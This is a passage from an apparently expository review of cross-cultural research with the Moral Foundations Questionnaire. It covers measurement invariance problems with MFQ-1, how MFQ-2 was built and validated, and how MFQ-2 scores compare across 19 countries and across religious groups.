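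The five-foundation model failed in all nine countries of the first set, including the United States and Germany. In each country, the estimated correlation between at least two foundations was above 1, which is impossible and suggests that the model had more foundations than the answers could distinguish. The researchers then pooled the nine countries and looked at which items went together. Only 10 of the 20 items went most closely with the foundation they were written for. The four loyalty items fell into three clusters. Love of country was in one. Pride in the country's history and loyalty to family were in another, with items on sex roles and respectful children. Betrayal of one's group was in a third, with items on decency and disgust.

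A model rebuilt along these lines ran in six of the nine countries in the second set, but in only two of the nine in the third. Across the six countries, the fit index was .870 when only the grouping of items had to match, .819 when loadings also had to be equal, and .621 when intercepts did too. So even the rebuilt model fitted poorly, and the fit dropped by far the most when intercepts had to be equal, which is required for comparing country averages.

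Iurino and Saucier suggest several possible reasons for the questionnaire's poor results. They used the short form, kept the items in a fixed order, paid their participants and had only a few hundred people per country. But two other questionnaires did better with the same respondents. One was the Social Axioms Survey, which measures general beliefs about how the world works. Researchers from several countries designed it together from the outset, whereas MFQ-1 was first written in English in the United States and others translated it later.

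Scores can also fail to be comparable between groups within one country. In 2016 the psychologist Don Davis and his colleagues found that the five-foundation model fitted poorly in an American sample with more Black participants than earlier studies had included. When they analyzed each foundation separately, Black and white college students had equal loadings but unequal intercepts. Researchers could therefore study what purity correlates with in both groups, but a difference in the two average purity scores would be hard to interpret, even though everyone had answered in English.

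De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave the Dutch short form to 1,496 students in Ghent, Belgium. The software could not fit a five-foundation model because fairness and purity were too highly correlated, so they instead used three broad concerns resembling Shweder's three ethics. They found unequal loadings between men and women, but the evidence for this is weak. Their test easily rejects equality in large samples, and the fit index did not get worse when they forced the loadings to be equal. The more serious problem is that the index was only about .70 to begin with, so they had no good model for comparing men and women.

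The comparison of Iran and the United States that Atari, Graham and Dehghani published in 2020 failed at all three levels, because the items grouped differently and both the loadings and the intercepts differed. Atari and colleagues also mention a British study that found two concerns, compassion and traditionalism, instead of the five the theory predicts. In another study, of young Muslim adults in the Pakistani province of Punjab, the researchers concluded that MFQ-1 could not reliably measure the original foundations.

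### Why one study found the five foundations everywhere

Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) seem to contradict all this in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*. They tested the short form in 30 societies and found the same five foundations in Western and non-Western samples.

Part of the explanation is that they compared one WEIRD group with one non-WEIRD group, whereas Iurino and Saucier required the model to work in each country separately. Pooling people into large groups makes estimates more stable but averages away differences among the countries in each group, such as those between Japan and Ethiopia. Atari and colleagues object to the two-way split because they think societies lie along a continuum of cultural distance.

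The studies also disagree less than their titles suggest. Doğruyol and colleagues found that the loadings differed between the two groups. Their result supports the theory's claim that there are several moral concerns, but it does not justify comparing countries' averages, because that requires equal loadings and equal intercepts. Anyone who cites the study as proof that MFQ-1 works across cultures is confusing these two claims.

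Question format explains some of the remaining problem. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed five samples totalling 464,229 people, using a model in which each answer depends on the foundation and on whether the item asks for relevance or agreement. This model fitted the data much better than the usual one, and it changed the strength of the correlations between the foundations and people's other attitudes. A person who calls most considerations "very relevant" does so partly because of how she answers that kind of question, but the usual model counts this habit as moral concern.

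Iurino and Saucier found the same pattern in their pooled data, where loyalty, authority and purity items tended to cluster by question format. Statements about disgusting acts, sex roles and family went together, and so did ratings of how relevant decency, disgust and betrayal are. They also tried to correct for format, but the short form has only two items per foundation in each format, too few for the software to estimate the model.

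Atari and colleagues regard the relevance items as a source of confusion and low reliability, while Wormley and colleagues advise keeping them and accounting for the question format in the model. A better-fitting model helps compare countries only if its loadings and intercepts are equal across countries, and good fit in a very large sample does not show that they are.

### Items that hold together badly

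The low reliability is a separate problem. Psychologists measure how consistent a scale's items are with one another using Cronbach's alpha, which usually lies between 0 and 1 and by convention should be at least .70. When Atari and colleagues gave the full MFQ-1 to 840 people in the United States and India, alpha was .66 for care, .64 for fairness, .79 for loyalty, .78 for authority and .86 for purity. In the Ghent sample, the short form's alphas were much lower, from .41 for fairness to .53 for authority. Shorter scales tend to have lower alphas, but these are very low even for four items.

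A low alpha can come from random error or from items that measure different things. Random error matters less for countries than for individuals, because it cancels out over a thousand people. Items that measure different things can still distort a country's average. A German who is loyal to her family, her town and her football club may not be proud of her country's history, for reasons that have little to do with how loyal she is. Her answers to the loyalty items will then be inconsistent, and the average German loyalty score will depend partly on twentieth-century history.

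Atari and colleagues report that reliability is especially poor for care and fairness in less WEIRD populations, which makes it harder to compare moral priorities. Accounts of morality outside the West usually focus on loyalty, authority and purity, but any claim that people there rank these above care also needs a good measure of care.

The purity item about calling some acts wrong because they are "unnatural" was also hard to translate. In English the word has long hinted at sexual acts in particular, but a literal translation may suggest only something artificial. The item about God's approval is easier to translate, but it measures belief in God along with purity, so it will tend to give religious countries higher scores. It can also inflate the link between purity and religious attendance, one of the findings that researchers cite as evidence that the purity scale works.

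### Whether the tests are too strict

Few questionnaires pass the scalar test in many countries at once, and some researchers think the problem is the test. *The mismeasure of culture* (Kusano, Napier and Jost, 2025) makes the most developed case for this view, and cites Iurino and Saucier's study as one that discourages research across countries. Jost is the political psychologist who objected to calling the binding foundations "moral".

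They start with the history of invariance tests, which psychologists developed with exams and hiring in mind, after a long and ugly dispute over racial differences in intelligence scores. An employer choosing between two applicants should want a test whose results don't depend on which group they come from. But a researcher comparing societies wants to know how the groups differ, and a method that treats every influence of culture on an answer as a bias may remove the differences she is studying.

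Kusano and his co-authors argue that when nearly everyone in a country strongly agrees with an item on a scale with fixed ends, the answers hardly vary, which leaves little information for a model that relies on how answers vary together. They demonstrate this with data from 30 countries on a scale that Jost helped create, which measures how fair and legitimate people find their own society. In Serbia, Lebanon and Greece, people largely agreed that the system was unfair, and the model fitted badly. The equal-intercepts test gave acceptable results only for the six countries where opinions varied most, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia.

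A more lenient technique, the alignment method, accepts that some items are unequal and estimates averages anyway. It shrank the spread between countries from 0.70 to 0.14 and moved Serbia, Greece and Türkiye slightly above India, although people in India had been far more positive about their system. The unadjusted averages matched outside evidence fairly well. People thought their system fairer in countries with better government, as measured by the World Bank, with a correlation of about .60. The researchers conclude that agreement with such evidence is a better test of a country score than invariance.

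The dispute was already several years old. Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers overstated the problem, and repeated in *Against the Mainstream* that unequal parameters arise arithmetically when groups with very different averages answer on a scale with fixed endpoints. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of the Welzel group's key arguments were conceptually and statistically wrong. In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues agreed that a narrow use of the standard tests can mislead, but denied that a measure is proved unbiased when it correlates with other variables as expected.

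*The mismeasure of comparability*, a preprint replying to Kusano and his co-authors, illustrates this objection by simulating data like theirs. In the simulation, unequal intercepts can weaken the correlation between country scores and an outside measure and make it unstable. They can also strengthen the correlation if the bias runs in the same direction as the real differences, or suppress it if the bias runs the other way. A strong correlation with outside evidence therefore cannot show that the scores are free of bias. For example, a researcher who checked countries' purity scores against their church attendance would find agreement, but the item about God would have produced some of it by itself. The preprint does accept that invariance alone should not decide whether a comparison goes ahead, and recommends asking what causes the inequality in each item.

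Near-unanimity cannot explain most of what went wrong with MFQ-1. The five-foundation model broke down among students in the United States and Germany, and intercepts differed between Black and white Americans at college. None of these groups is an obvious case of a society where everyone gives the same extreme answer. The theory also makes the tests harder to dismiss. Sokolov explains that some indices add up separate facts that need not rise and fall together, as a measure of poverty might combine income and housing. But under moral foundations theory, answers about betrayal, family and country all express one underlying sensitivity to loyalty. If those answers do not go together in most countries, that counts against the measure and possibly against the theory.

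A middle position is gaining some support. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) treats invariance as valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of countries. On this view, a cautious researcher could give some credence to a large difference in MFQ-1 scores if it also appeared in other evidence. The East–West differences of 2011 do not meet this standard, because they were small and came from volunteers who had all answered in English.

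## How the revised questionnaire was built and what it repaired

Atari, Haidt, Graham and three co-authors replaced MFQ-1 with an entirely new set of statements. They tested the statements in at least two countries at every stage and in 2023 published the 36 they kept as the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire–2* (MFQ-2).

The new questionnaire has a single format. Atari and colleagues dropped the half of MFQ-1 that asks how relevant a consideration is, so the difference between two kinds of question no longer affects the scores. They also replaced the agree–disagree scale, which survey researchers had warned them about. People now rate each statement from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). This suits statements about feelings, which the team included in large numbers because their theory holds that moral judgment begins as a quick intuition. One such statement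 is about being pained to see someone ignore another person's needs. The scale suits "We all need to learn from our elders" less well, because that is an opinion about people in general.

### From 116 statements to 36

Atari drafted 20 to 25 statements for each foundation, his co-authors added more, and the group settled on 116 after seven meetings. They then cut the list in four rounds and compared the result with MFQ-1 in a fifth study.

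| Date | Who answered | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 494 people in the United States, 346 in India | 116, cut to 90 |
| September 2020 | 491 in the United States, 380 in India, 100 in Iran | 90, cut to 71 |
| January 2021 | 515 in the United States, 517 in Ecuador, 517 in China | 71, cut to 50 |
| May 2021 | 3,902 in 19 other countries | 50, cut to 36 |
| September 2021 | 1,410, mostly in the United States, the rest in India and Canada | final 36, alongside MFQ-1 |

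The early samples were volunteers. In Iran the team advertised on social media and stopped at 100 people, half the planned number, because economic sanctions prevented them from paying anyone. From January 2021 a commercial survey company supplied about 205 people in each of the 19 countries, matched to the country's population on characteristics such as age and gender. The team removed everyone who failed an attention check.

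The researchers chose Iran because MFQ-1 had worked especially badly there, and Ecuador and China because both are culturally distant from the United States and from each other. In each round they discarded statements that nearly everyone rated at the same end of the scale, that fit poorly with the other statements for their foundation, or that repeated another statement. Respondents outside the West therefore influenced which statements were kept, which they had not done with MFQ-1.

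The first round of cuts also changed what the questionnaire can detect, because it removed every statement worded against its own foundation, such as the claim that nothing about the human body is sacred. The item-by-item results in Atari and colleagues' supplement suggest why these statements were removed. Americans who scored high on authority in MFQ-1 tended to reject the statement that rebelling against authorities is sometimes justified (a correlation of −.50), but among Indian participants the two were almost unrelated (.03). Indians also agreed more than Americans both that everyone should love their own country (an average of 4.30 against 2.87) and that they wished the world had no nations or borders (3.77 against 2.62). A person can sincerely hold both views, but a habit of agreeing with statements would produce the same pattern.

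Removing such items made the scales more consistent. But agreeing with any of the 36 remaining statements now raises the score for its foundation, so a person who agrees with everything gets the top score on all six. The questionnaire cannot distinguish that person from someone with strong moral concerns of every kind.

Loyalty to family disappeared as well. In the second round, the original list's several statements about it were more closely associated with authority than with loyalty to one's country. One statement was originally about the strength a family draws from its members' loyalty to each other, but the final version is about a sports team. Three of the six loyalty items now concern the respondent's country, and these load most strongly on the scale, at .70 to .83. The sports team item loads only .10 on loyalty and .36 on authority.

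### Why fairness became two foundations

Suppose three friends clear out a garage for 300 euros. One does half the work and the other two do a quarter each. An equal split gives each of them 100 euros, while a split by contribution gives the first 150 and the others 75 each. Either split can seem fair, and people who feel strongly about one may find the other insulting.

MFQ-1 had one fairness score. Critics objected that moral foundations theory left out the concern for equality, and in 2019 the psychologist Peter Meindl and colleagues found that people's views on justice and redistribution fell into two separable beliefs, about equality and proportionality. Atari and colleagues accepted this and split fairness in two. The theory's developers had written in 2011 that later research might show one of their five foundations to be two. Atari's team argues that equality and proportionality each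 meet the theory's criteria for a foundation, since both appear early in childhood, arouse quick feelings and exist in many cultures. They avoid the word "equity", which psychologists used for proportionality, because many people now use it to mean equal outcomes.

The team then checked whether the two scores were distinct. The scores would be negatively correlated if equality and proportionality were opposite ends of one scale, and strongly positively correlated if they were the same concern. Across the 19 countries the average correlation was .21, so a person's equality score predicts very little about their proportionality score. The correlation ranged from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. People on the left tended to score higher on equality and people on the right higher on proportionality, a difference that the old single fairness score had blurred.

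The positive correlations are slightly odd, though. One equality item is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and one proportionality item is that more hardworking people should end up with more money. It is hard to agree strongly with both, yet people in the Emirates who scored higher on one scale usually scored higher on the other. They may hold more complicated views than the items can capture, or they may tend to agree with whatever they read. The evidence that the two concerns are separate is good, but the exact size of the correlation in each country is doubtful.

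The equality scale is also narrower than its definition, which covers equal treatment and equal outcomes. All six final items are about equal outcomes, mostly money. In September 2020 the team dropped the statement that everyone should have equal opportunities in life, which averaged above 4 out of 5 in the United States, India and Iran. They kept the statement that everyone should ideally end up with roughly the same amount of money, which averaged 2.50, 3.20 and 2.68 in those countries. The choice makes sense because an item that nearly everyone endorses does little to tell people apart, but it lowers equality scores everywhere. A country's scores of 4 on care and 3 on equality therefore don't show that its people care less about equal treatment than about suffering.

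### How well the six foundations fit

Atari and colleagues report two kinds of fit. The more favorable one comes from a flexible model that allows every item to reflect all six foundations to some degree. This model had a comparative fit index of .979 on the pooled answers from all 19 countries.

The stricter model allows each item to reflect only its own foundation. When the team applied it to all 19 countries as separate groups, the fit index was .896, just under the .90 that many researchers accept and well short of the ideal .95. Another common index, which measures the model's average error, was .052, within the usual limit of .06. The team calls this strong evidence that the same six concerns underlie the answers everywhere, but "fairly good" would be more accurate.

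The results for individual countries, which Atari and colleagues give in the supplement, are weaker. The strict model's index ran from .79 in Argentina to .91 in the Emirates, and only the Emirates and New Zealand reached .90. The team then allowed 21 pairs of items to have something in common besides their foundation, such as the items on chastity and on virginity until marriage, which overlap in meaning. This change raised the average to .89, and eight of the 19 countries reached .90. Samples of about 205 people per country are small for a model of 36 items, and small samples tend to lower the index, so the questionnaire may not account for all of the shortfall.

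Even so, the revised questionnaire is an improvement. When Iurino and Saucier tested MFQ-1, the five-foundation model failed in all nine countries of their first set. The revised questionnaire's six-foundation model produced usable estimates in all 19 countries, including Nigeria, Peru and Saudi Arabia.

The scales are also more internally consistent. Cronbach's alpha was at least .80 for care and .79 for equality in every country, whereas MFQ-1 had been least reliable for care and fairness outside the West. Loyalty and authority never fell below .72. Proportionality fell below the conventional threshold of .70 only in Belgium, at .68, but purity did so in Argentina, Belgium, Egypt, France, Japan, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. The main paper prefers another coefficient, omega, which doesn't assume that all items reflect the concern equally strongly. By that measure even purity passes in every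 country, with values from .73 to .87.

*The immorality of too much money* (Trager and Atari, 2025) adds little independent support for these figures, because 3,902 of its participants are evidently the same people as in the original study. The paper examines how people in 20 countries judge excessive wealth, and it reports average alphas of .86 for care, .84 for equality, .83 for loyalty, .80 for authority, .76 for proportionality and .72 for purity. For 19 of the countries, the alphas are identical to those in the 2023 supplement to the second decimal, and the sample sizes match too. The only new figures come from 449 Americans, and they are respectable, with purity at .77.

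### Whether the country averages can be compared

Comparing averages across countries requires equal intercepts. With 19 countries, the traditional test for this almost always fails, because a few odd items are enough to cause a failure. Atari and colleagues instead used the alignment method, which is more lenient.

1. The software fits the model in each country without requiring any loadings or intercepts to be equal. For the time being it sets the average concern in every country to 0 and its spread to 1. This costs nothing, because the answers alone cannot settle the matter. The same high ratings could come from strong concern and ordinary intercepts or from ordinary concern and high intercepts.
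2. It then looks for the country averages and spreads that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across countries. The formula prefers a solution with a few large differences to one with many small differences.
3. Finally it tests which loadings and intercepts still differ, and the researchers count them. Bengt Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov, who developed the method, suggest that averages are trustworthy if no more than 25 percent are unequal.

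Alignment removes false differences between countries mainly through the preference in step two. In the earlier example, a secular and a religious country have equal concern for purity, and only the item about God differs, by 1.2 points. Alignment compares two explanations. If the concern is equal, five intercepts match and one differs by 1.2. If the religious country's concern is 0.2 higher, five intercepts differ by 0.2 and one by 1.0. The formula favors the first explanation, which is correct, so the false difference disappears.

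Alignment fails when most of the items are distorted in the same direction. If people in one country rate every statement 0.3 higher out of habit, raising the country's average by 0.3 makes all the intercepts match, so the habit is mistaken for a stronger concern. This is a serious problem for a questionnaire on which agreement always raises the score.

Six items in 19 countries make 114 intercepts per foundation. The shares that remained unequal were as follows.

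| Foundation | Unequal intercepts out of 114 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 13 | 11.4% |
| Authority | 19 | 16.7% |
| Equality | 25 | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 28 | 24.6% |
| Purity | 45 | 39.5% |

Only three loadings differed, all for purity. The team concludes that country averages are comparable for every foundation except purity, where it advises caution. This is convincing for care and proportionality. Loyalty passes by a single intercept, since one more unequal one would have put it over the limit, at 25.4 percent. The limit is only a rule of thumb, and with about 205 people per country, the test will miss some differences that a larger sample would reveal.

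The paper traces the trouble with purity mostly to Argentina and Chile, but they account for only ten of the 45 unequal intercepts. The other 35 are spread over the other 17 countries. The worst item, which compares the body to a temple with something sacred inside it, had an unequal intercept in ten countries. But a second statistic, which measures how much of the difference between countries' intercepts is explained by differences in the underlying concern, was .989 for purity, close to its maximum of 1. That suggests that many of the unequal intercepts differ by small amounts. A large gap in purity between two countries is therefore probably real, but small gaps and the exact size of any gap are unreliable.

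A traditional test in the supplement supports the same conclusion. Atari and colleagues compared Christians, Muslims and people with no religion across the 19 countries. The fit index fell by only .006 when they forced the loadings to be equal, but by .018 when they also forced the intercepts to be equal, which is more than the commonly used limit of .01. They recommend interpreting the religious differences with caution.

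### What the purity items measure

The purity scale has another problem that would remain even if all its intercepts were equal. The table gives the loadings Atari and colleagues report from the flexible model, and each item's strongest loading on any other foundation.

| Purity item | Loading on purity | Strongest elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chastity is an important virtue | .84 | .05 (care) |
| Admiring people who keep their virginity until marriage | .79 | .09 (authority) |
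| Feeling uneasy about an acquaintance's harmless sexual fetish | .48 | .12 (loyalty) |
| Being upset by foul language | .29 | .28 (loyalty) |
| Preferring natural medicines to identical artificial ones | .25 | .23 (equality) |
| Treating the body as a temple | .21 | .37 (authority) |

The items on sex define the purity factor, and the other three items load below .30, a common minimum. The team acknowledges the low loadings but still calls purity a "unified construct". A more natural reading is that the scale measures sexual restraint well and adds three loosely related opinions. The temple item, which comes closest to the theory's idea of keeping the body sacred, is more closely associated with authority than with purity.

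The scale also leaves out most of what led Haidt and Joseph to propose the foundation. It has no item on food, corpses, ritual washing or holy places. A man who would be horrified to eat meat while mourning his father, but has no strong opinion about other people's virginity, could score lower on purity than an American evangelical who has never followed a food rule. The original list included statements on touching a corpse out of curiosity, on alcohol polluting the soul and on foods with artificial ingredients, but none of them are in the final scale.

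A purity score is the simple average of six items, so weak items count as much as strong ones. The country scores therefore mix sexual conservatism with attitudes to swearing, natural medicine and the sacredness of the body, in proportions that have no theoretical basis. Claiming that a country cares more about purity in general would require evidence on the kinds of purity the questionnaire doesn't cover.

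MFQ-2 did fix one problem by no longer asking whether God would approve, so believers don't gain points simply for believing. In the mostly American sample of September 2021, purity still correlated at .72 with a measure of religious practice and belief, but only at .40 with sensitivity to disgust, the emotion that the theory ties to purity. The team argues that the link with religion is now free of the old distortion. Dropping the item about God did remove the distortion it caused, but religions also teach chastity, so a scale built around chastity will always partly measure religious upbringing.

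### Predicting other answers

The revised questionnaire also predicted people's other traits and attitudes better than the original. In September 2021, 1,410 people filled in both versions along with questionnaires on matters such as empathy, religiosity, collectivism and support for redistribution. MFQ-2 explained an average of 37 percent of the variance in 30 scores from these other questionnaires, compared with 30 percent for MFQ-1. It still explained more when the team left out proportionality, so the gain doesn't come only from having a sixth scale.

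The gain is worth having, though it is probably smaller than it looks. Some of the outcomes are close to the new items. A person who thinks that equal incomes would solve many social problems will naturally favour higher taxes to help the poor, and equality correlated at .56 with support for redistribution. Other results are puzzling. People who scored higher on equality also more strongly preferred distributing rewards by merit (.42), and people who scored higher on purity also scored higher on a scale of psychopathic traits (.43), which includes the statement "I enjoy manipulating other people's feelings". A few respondents who agreed with almost everything would explain both. All 30 outcomes were self-reported, so the study does not show whether anyone acts on these concerns.

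### Tests by other researchers

In 2024 a team in Türkiye looked at behaviour. They gave MFQ-2 to a sample that matched the Turkish population in age and gender, along with the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, which measures Curry's seven kinds of cooperation. After they removed people who had not finished and 118 whose combinations of answers were unusual, 1,099 remained. The six foundations fitted these answers very well, with a fit index of .990 in the flexible model, though removing unusual answers will have helped. Five items, three of them about authority, were more strongly associated with a foundation other than their own.

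Participants also played two games with money. In the first, each person decided how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers would double and divide equally. In the second, one person decided how much of a sum to share with someone who had no say. To keep the cost down, the researchers paid out the results for only two participants, chosen by lot, and their partners.

The cooperation questionnaire's scales correlated more strongly with the amounts people gave (.11 to .22) than the MFQ-2 scales did (almost zero to .09), but even a correlation of .22 accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation. MFQ-2 did better on the study's wider set of outcomes, which included religiosity, political views and reasoning style. It explained 12 percent of the variance in those outcomes, compared with 5 percent for the cooperation questionnaire.

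The comparison was not entirely even. Both games are about cooperation, the subject of the rival theory, and neither gives people a chance to show loyalty, respect or purity. The two questionnaires also used different formats. The Turkish team used only the relevance half of the cooperation questionnaire, because the other half had performed poorly in earlier studies. The relevance format, which MFQ-2 abandoned, therefore seems to work well enough for the rival questionnaire. Still, a person's MFQ-2 score is a weak predictor of how generous they will be with real money.

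The Turkish data also cast doubt on the division into individualizing and binding foundations. The two sets were so highly correlated that the researchers preferred a model with a single general factor above all six foundations. When they sorted the participants by their answers, they got two groups of similar size, one scoring high on every foundation and the other low. The participants differed mainly in how strongly they endorsed moral statements in general. Some of that difference may be real moral seriousness and some a habit of agreeing, but the researchers could not separate the two.

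Zakharin and Bates tested MFQ-2 in Britain and the United States in 2023 and supported its six foundations, except that loyalty worked better as two concerns, one for the nation and one for a closer group they call the clan. They had already found the same split in MFQ-1. It fits the history of the items, in which loyalty to family drifted towards authority while loyalty to country stayed at the centre of the scale. A Kenyan who would do anything for her relatives but distrusts the state could score lower on loyalty than a patriotic Frenchman who isn't close to his family.

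*Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) is a protocol for testing this split on about 1,200 Germans. It was published in March 2026 and contains no results. The researchers set out their hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data so that they can't adjust them afterwards to suit the answers. They expect purity and loyalty to be the most difficult scales in a secular country. If the full questionnaire fits badly, they will report that and may also try it without its worst item. They treat the answers as a seven-point scale, and one of their attention checks tells people to choose "strongly agree". The original has five points and asks how well a statement describes the respondent. If the German version does use a different scale, its averages can't be compared directly with those of the 19 countries.

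Musa and colleagues also mention recent validations in Poland and Italy, and describe MFQ-2 as valid across populations that include the United States, India, Iran and China. The 2023 study supports a weaker claim about those last four countries, because people there helped to choose the items but none of the four was among the 19 countries in the alignment analysis. The study did not include Brazil or Indonesia at any stage. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people, and a validation within either country would show only that the six concerns can be told apart there. To compare India's average with Nigeria's, researchers would have to analyse the answers from both countries together and check that the intercepts match.

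## What the scores of 19 countries show

Almost everything psychologists know from MFQ-2 about moral differences between countries comes from the answers 3,902 people in 19 countries gave in May 2021. Atari and colleagues started with a list of countries at different cultural distances from the United States and kept those where a survey company could recruit a representative online panel.

The table gives average scores on the questionnaire's 1 to 5 scale for nine of the countries, starting with the one most culturally distant from the United States. Ireland has no distance figure.

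| Country | Distance | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | .234 | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Nigeria | .130 | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 |
| Japan | .115 | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| Peru | .090 | 3.62 | 2.63 | 3.75 | 3.73 | 3.81 | 3.00 |
| Russia | .085 | 3.96 | 3.24 | 4.27 | 3.87 | 3.68 | 3.25 |
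| France | .079 | 4.08 | 3.23 | 4.12 | 3.86 | 3.88 | 3.09 |
| Mexico | .077 | 3.77 | 2.87 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| New Zealand | .053 | 3.84 | 2.61 | 3.61 | 3.22 | 3.48 | 2.58 |
| Ireland | none | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |

With about 205 people per country, each average is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way, so gaps smaller than that mean little. People within a country also differ a great deal. New Zealanders' purity scores have a standard deviation of 0.98, so about one in six scored above 3.5, higher than the average Russian. Differences between countries make up about 30 percent of the variation in purity scores and only about 14 percent of the variation in care scores, and the rest is variation among people in the same country.

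### Scores and cultural distance

The distance figures come from a measure that Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues published in 2020. Two populations whose answers are distributed identically have a distance of 0. The maximum of 1 would require everyone in one population to agree with each other and disagree with everyone in the other. Real countries are far below 1 because their citizens disagree with each other about most things. Even Egypt is only .234 from the United States.

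Atari and colleagues correlated each respondent's six scores with the distance of his or her country.

| Foundation | Correlation with distance | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | .43 | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 |
| Loyalty | .25 | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 |
| Proportionality | .18 | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 |
| Care | .16 | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 |
| Equality | .16 | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 |
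| Authority | .15 | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 |

The team widened its margins of error because neighbouring countries, such as Belgium and France, tend to resemble each other and so aren't fully independent evidence. It also applied a stricter threshold because it was testing six foundations at once. The correlation for equality is as large as the one for care, but it did not pass the threshold because the estimate was less certain.

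People in culturally distant countries therefore endorse nearly every moral concern a little more strongly, including care. Endorsement of purity increases by far the most with distance, followed by loyalty. Surprisingly, authority rises no more with distance than care does, so these data give little support to the standard view that deference to parents, elders and leaders separates traditional societies from the liberal West. Atari and colleagues name only purity and loyalty as the "least WEIRD" foundations.

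The correlations cover only 14 of the 19 countries, because Belgium, Ireland, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had no distance figure. Including these five would probably have strengthened the result for purity. Saudi Arabia (3.98) and the Emirates (3.74) score high on purity and are presumably far from the United States culturally, while Ireland scores low and is presumably close.

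Fourteen countries is still a small sample, and Egypt is an outlier that accounts for almost two thirds of the variation in distance. The next most distant country, Morocco, is at .149. Correlating distance with the 14 country averages, instead of with individual people, gives .80 for purity and .38 for care. Country averages usually produce higher correlations because they smooth out individual differences. Without Egypt, the correlation falls to .70 for purity and .11 for care. Without Japan, they rise to .86 and .68. The link between distance and purity therefore remains when either country is removed, but the link with care is very uncertain. The same caution applies to authority, whose correlation of .34 is close to that for care.

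Cultural distance also doesn't show how a country differs from the United States. Japan and Nigeria are about equally far from it, but Nigeria's purity score is 3.80 and Japan's is 2.63. A country can be distant because it is devout, or because it is secular in a different way. The sample includes several devout countries, but Japan is the only one from East Asia. If China, South Korea and Vietnam had taken part, the correlation for purity might well have been weaker.

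### Care against the other concerns

Within each of the 19 countries, including Egypt, purity scores lower than care. The gap is 1.50 points in Ireland, 1.26 in New Zealand, 0.52 in Nigeria and 0.19 in Egypt. Purity therefore seems to count for more relative to care in Egypt and Nigeria than in Ireland, though unequal purity intercepts make this comparison between countries less certain.

Authority scores higher than care in only three countries, all in Latin America: Peru (by 0.19), Mexico (by 0.17) and Colombia (by 0.01, effectively a tie). Their distances from the United States are modest (.077 to .102). The pattern does not divide Western countries from the rest, since authority is 0.20 below care in both Egypt and France. The gap is wider in New Zealand (0.36) and Ireland (0.52), so authority may count for less in rich English-speaking countries.

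Loyalty scores higher than care in Peru, Egypt, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, by 0.11 at most. Proportionality scores higher than care more often than any other foundation does, in Argentina, France, Japan, Mexico, Peru and Russia. Its 0.31 lead in Russia is the largest that any foundation has over care in the 19 countries. Someone looking for a majority view that doesn't put care first would find a stronger case for rewarding hard work than for obedience or chastity.

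Care has the highest score in nine countries and ties with proportionality for the highest in Belgium. Equality or purity always has the lowest. These rankings partly reflect the choice of statements, such as the narrow ones about equality, so a gap between two foundations in one country is hard to interpret. Comparing the size of that gap between countries is safer, because people in each country responded to the same statements.

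Respondents rated one statement at a time, so nobody had to choose between, for example, comforting a cousin and obeying the grandfather who had sent him away. A Nigerian who gives 4.3 to care and 4.2 to authority has said that both matter very much to her, but not which she would put first if they conflicted.

### Japan and response style

Japan has the lowest average on five of the six scales and the fifth lowest on purity. Taken at face value, these scores mean that Japanese people care less on average about suffering, cheating, their country and their elders than people in any other country in the sample. Atari and colleagues do not comment on this.

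The likelier explanation is response style, a habit of using rating scales that differs between populations. Survey researchers have often found that Japanese respondents avoid the ends of a scale. MFQ-2 may make this worse because it asks how well each statement describes the respondent, and a modest person may hesitate to say that being empathetic describes her "extremely well". If a woman in Osaka and a woman in Cairo are equally upset when a neighbour is treated cruelly, but one marks 3 and the other marks 5, the averages will show a difference in moral concern that comes only from how they use the scale.

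Egypt looks like the opposite case. It has the highest average on every scale except authority, where Nigeria is 0.03 ahead. As in the Emirates, a general readiness to agree could explain why Egyptians scored highest on both equality and proportionality. It would also help explain why the correlations of distance with care, equality, proportionality and authority are so similar, at .15 to .18. A real tendency to take morality more seriously would help explain that too.

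Subtracting one score from another removes the effect of any answering habit that shifts every answer by the same amount. Japan and New Zealand have similarly low purity scores (2.63 and 2.58). But Japan's purity score is only 0.40 below its care score, compared with 1.26 in New Zealand and 0.52 in Nigeria, so by this measure Japan is closer to Nigeria.

Neither picture is quite trustworthy. Subtraction also removes any real difference in overall moral concern, and it doesn't correct for the smaller gaps between answers from people who avoid the ends of the scale. Japan's six averages span only 0.87 points, compared with 1.50 in Ireland. Egypt's span 0.86, perhaps because answers that are already close to 5 have little room to differ. Anyone who converts such averages into weights has to decide how to handle these problems, and the decision can move a country from one end of the ranking to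 the other.

### Religion

Atari and colleagues also compared people by religion, leaving out groups that were too small.

| Group | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims (909) | 4.18 | 3.37 | 4.15 | 4.16 | 4.03 | 3.94 |
| Christians (1,803) | 4.03 | 2.95 | 3.92 | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.21 |
| No religion (815) | 3.72 | 2.81 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 3.26 | 2.45 |

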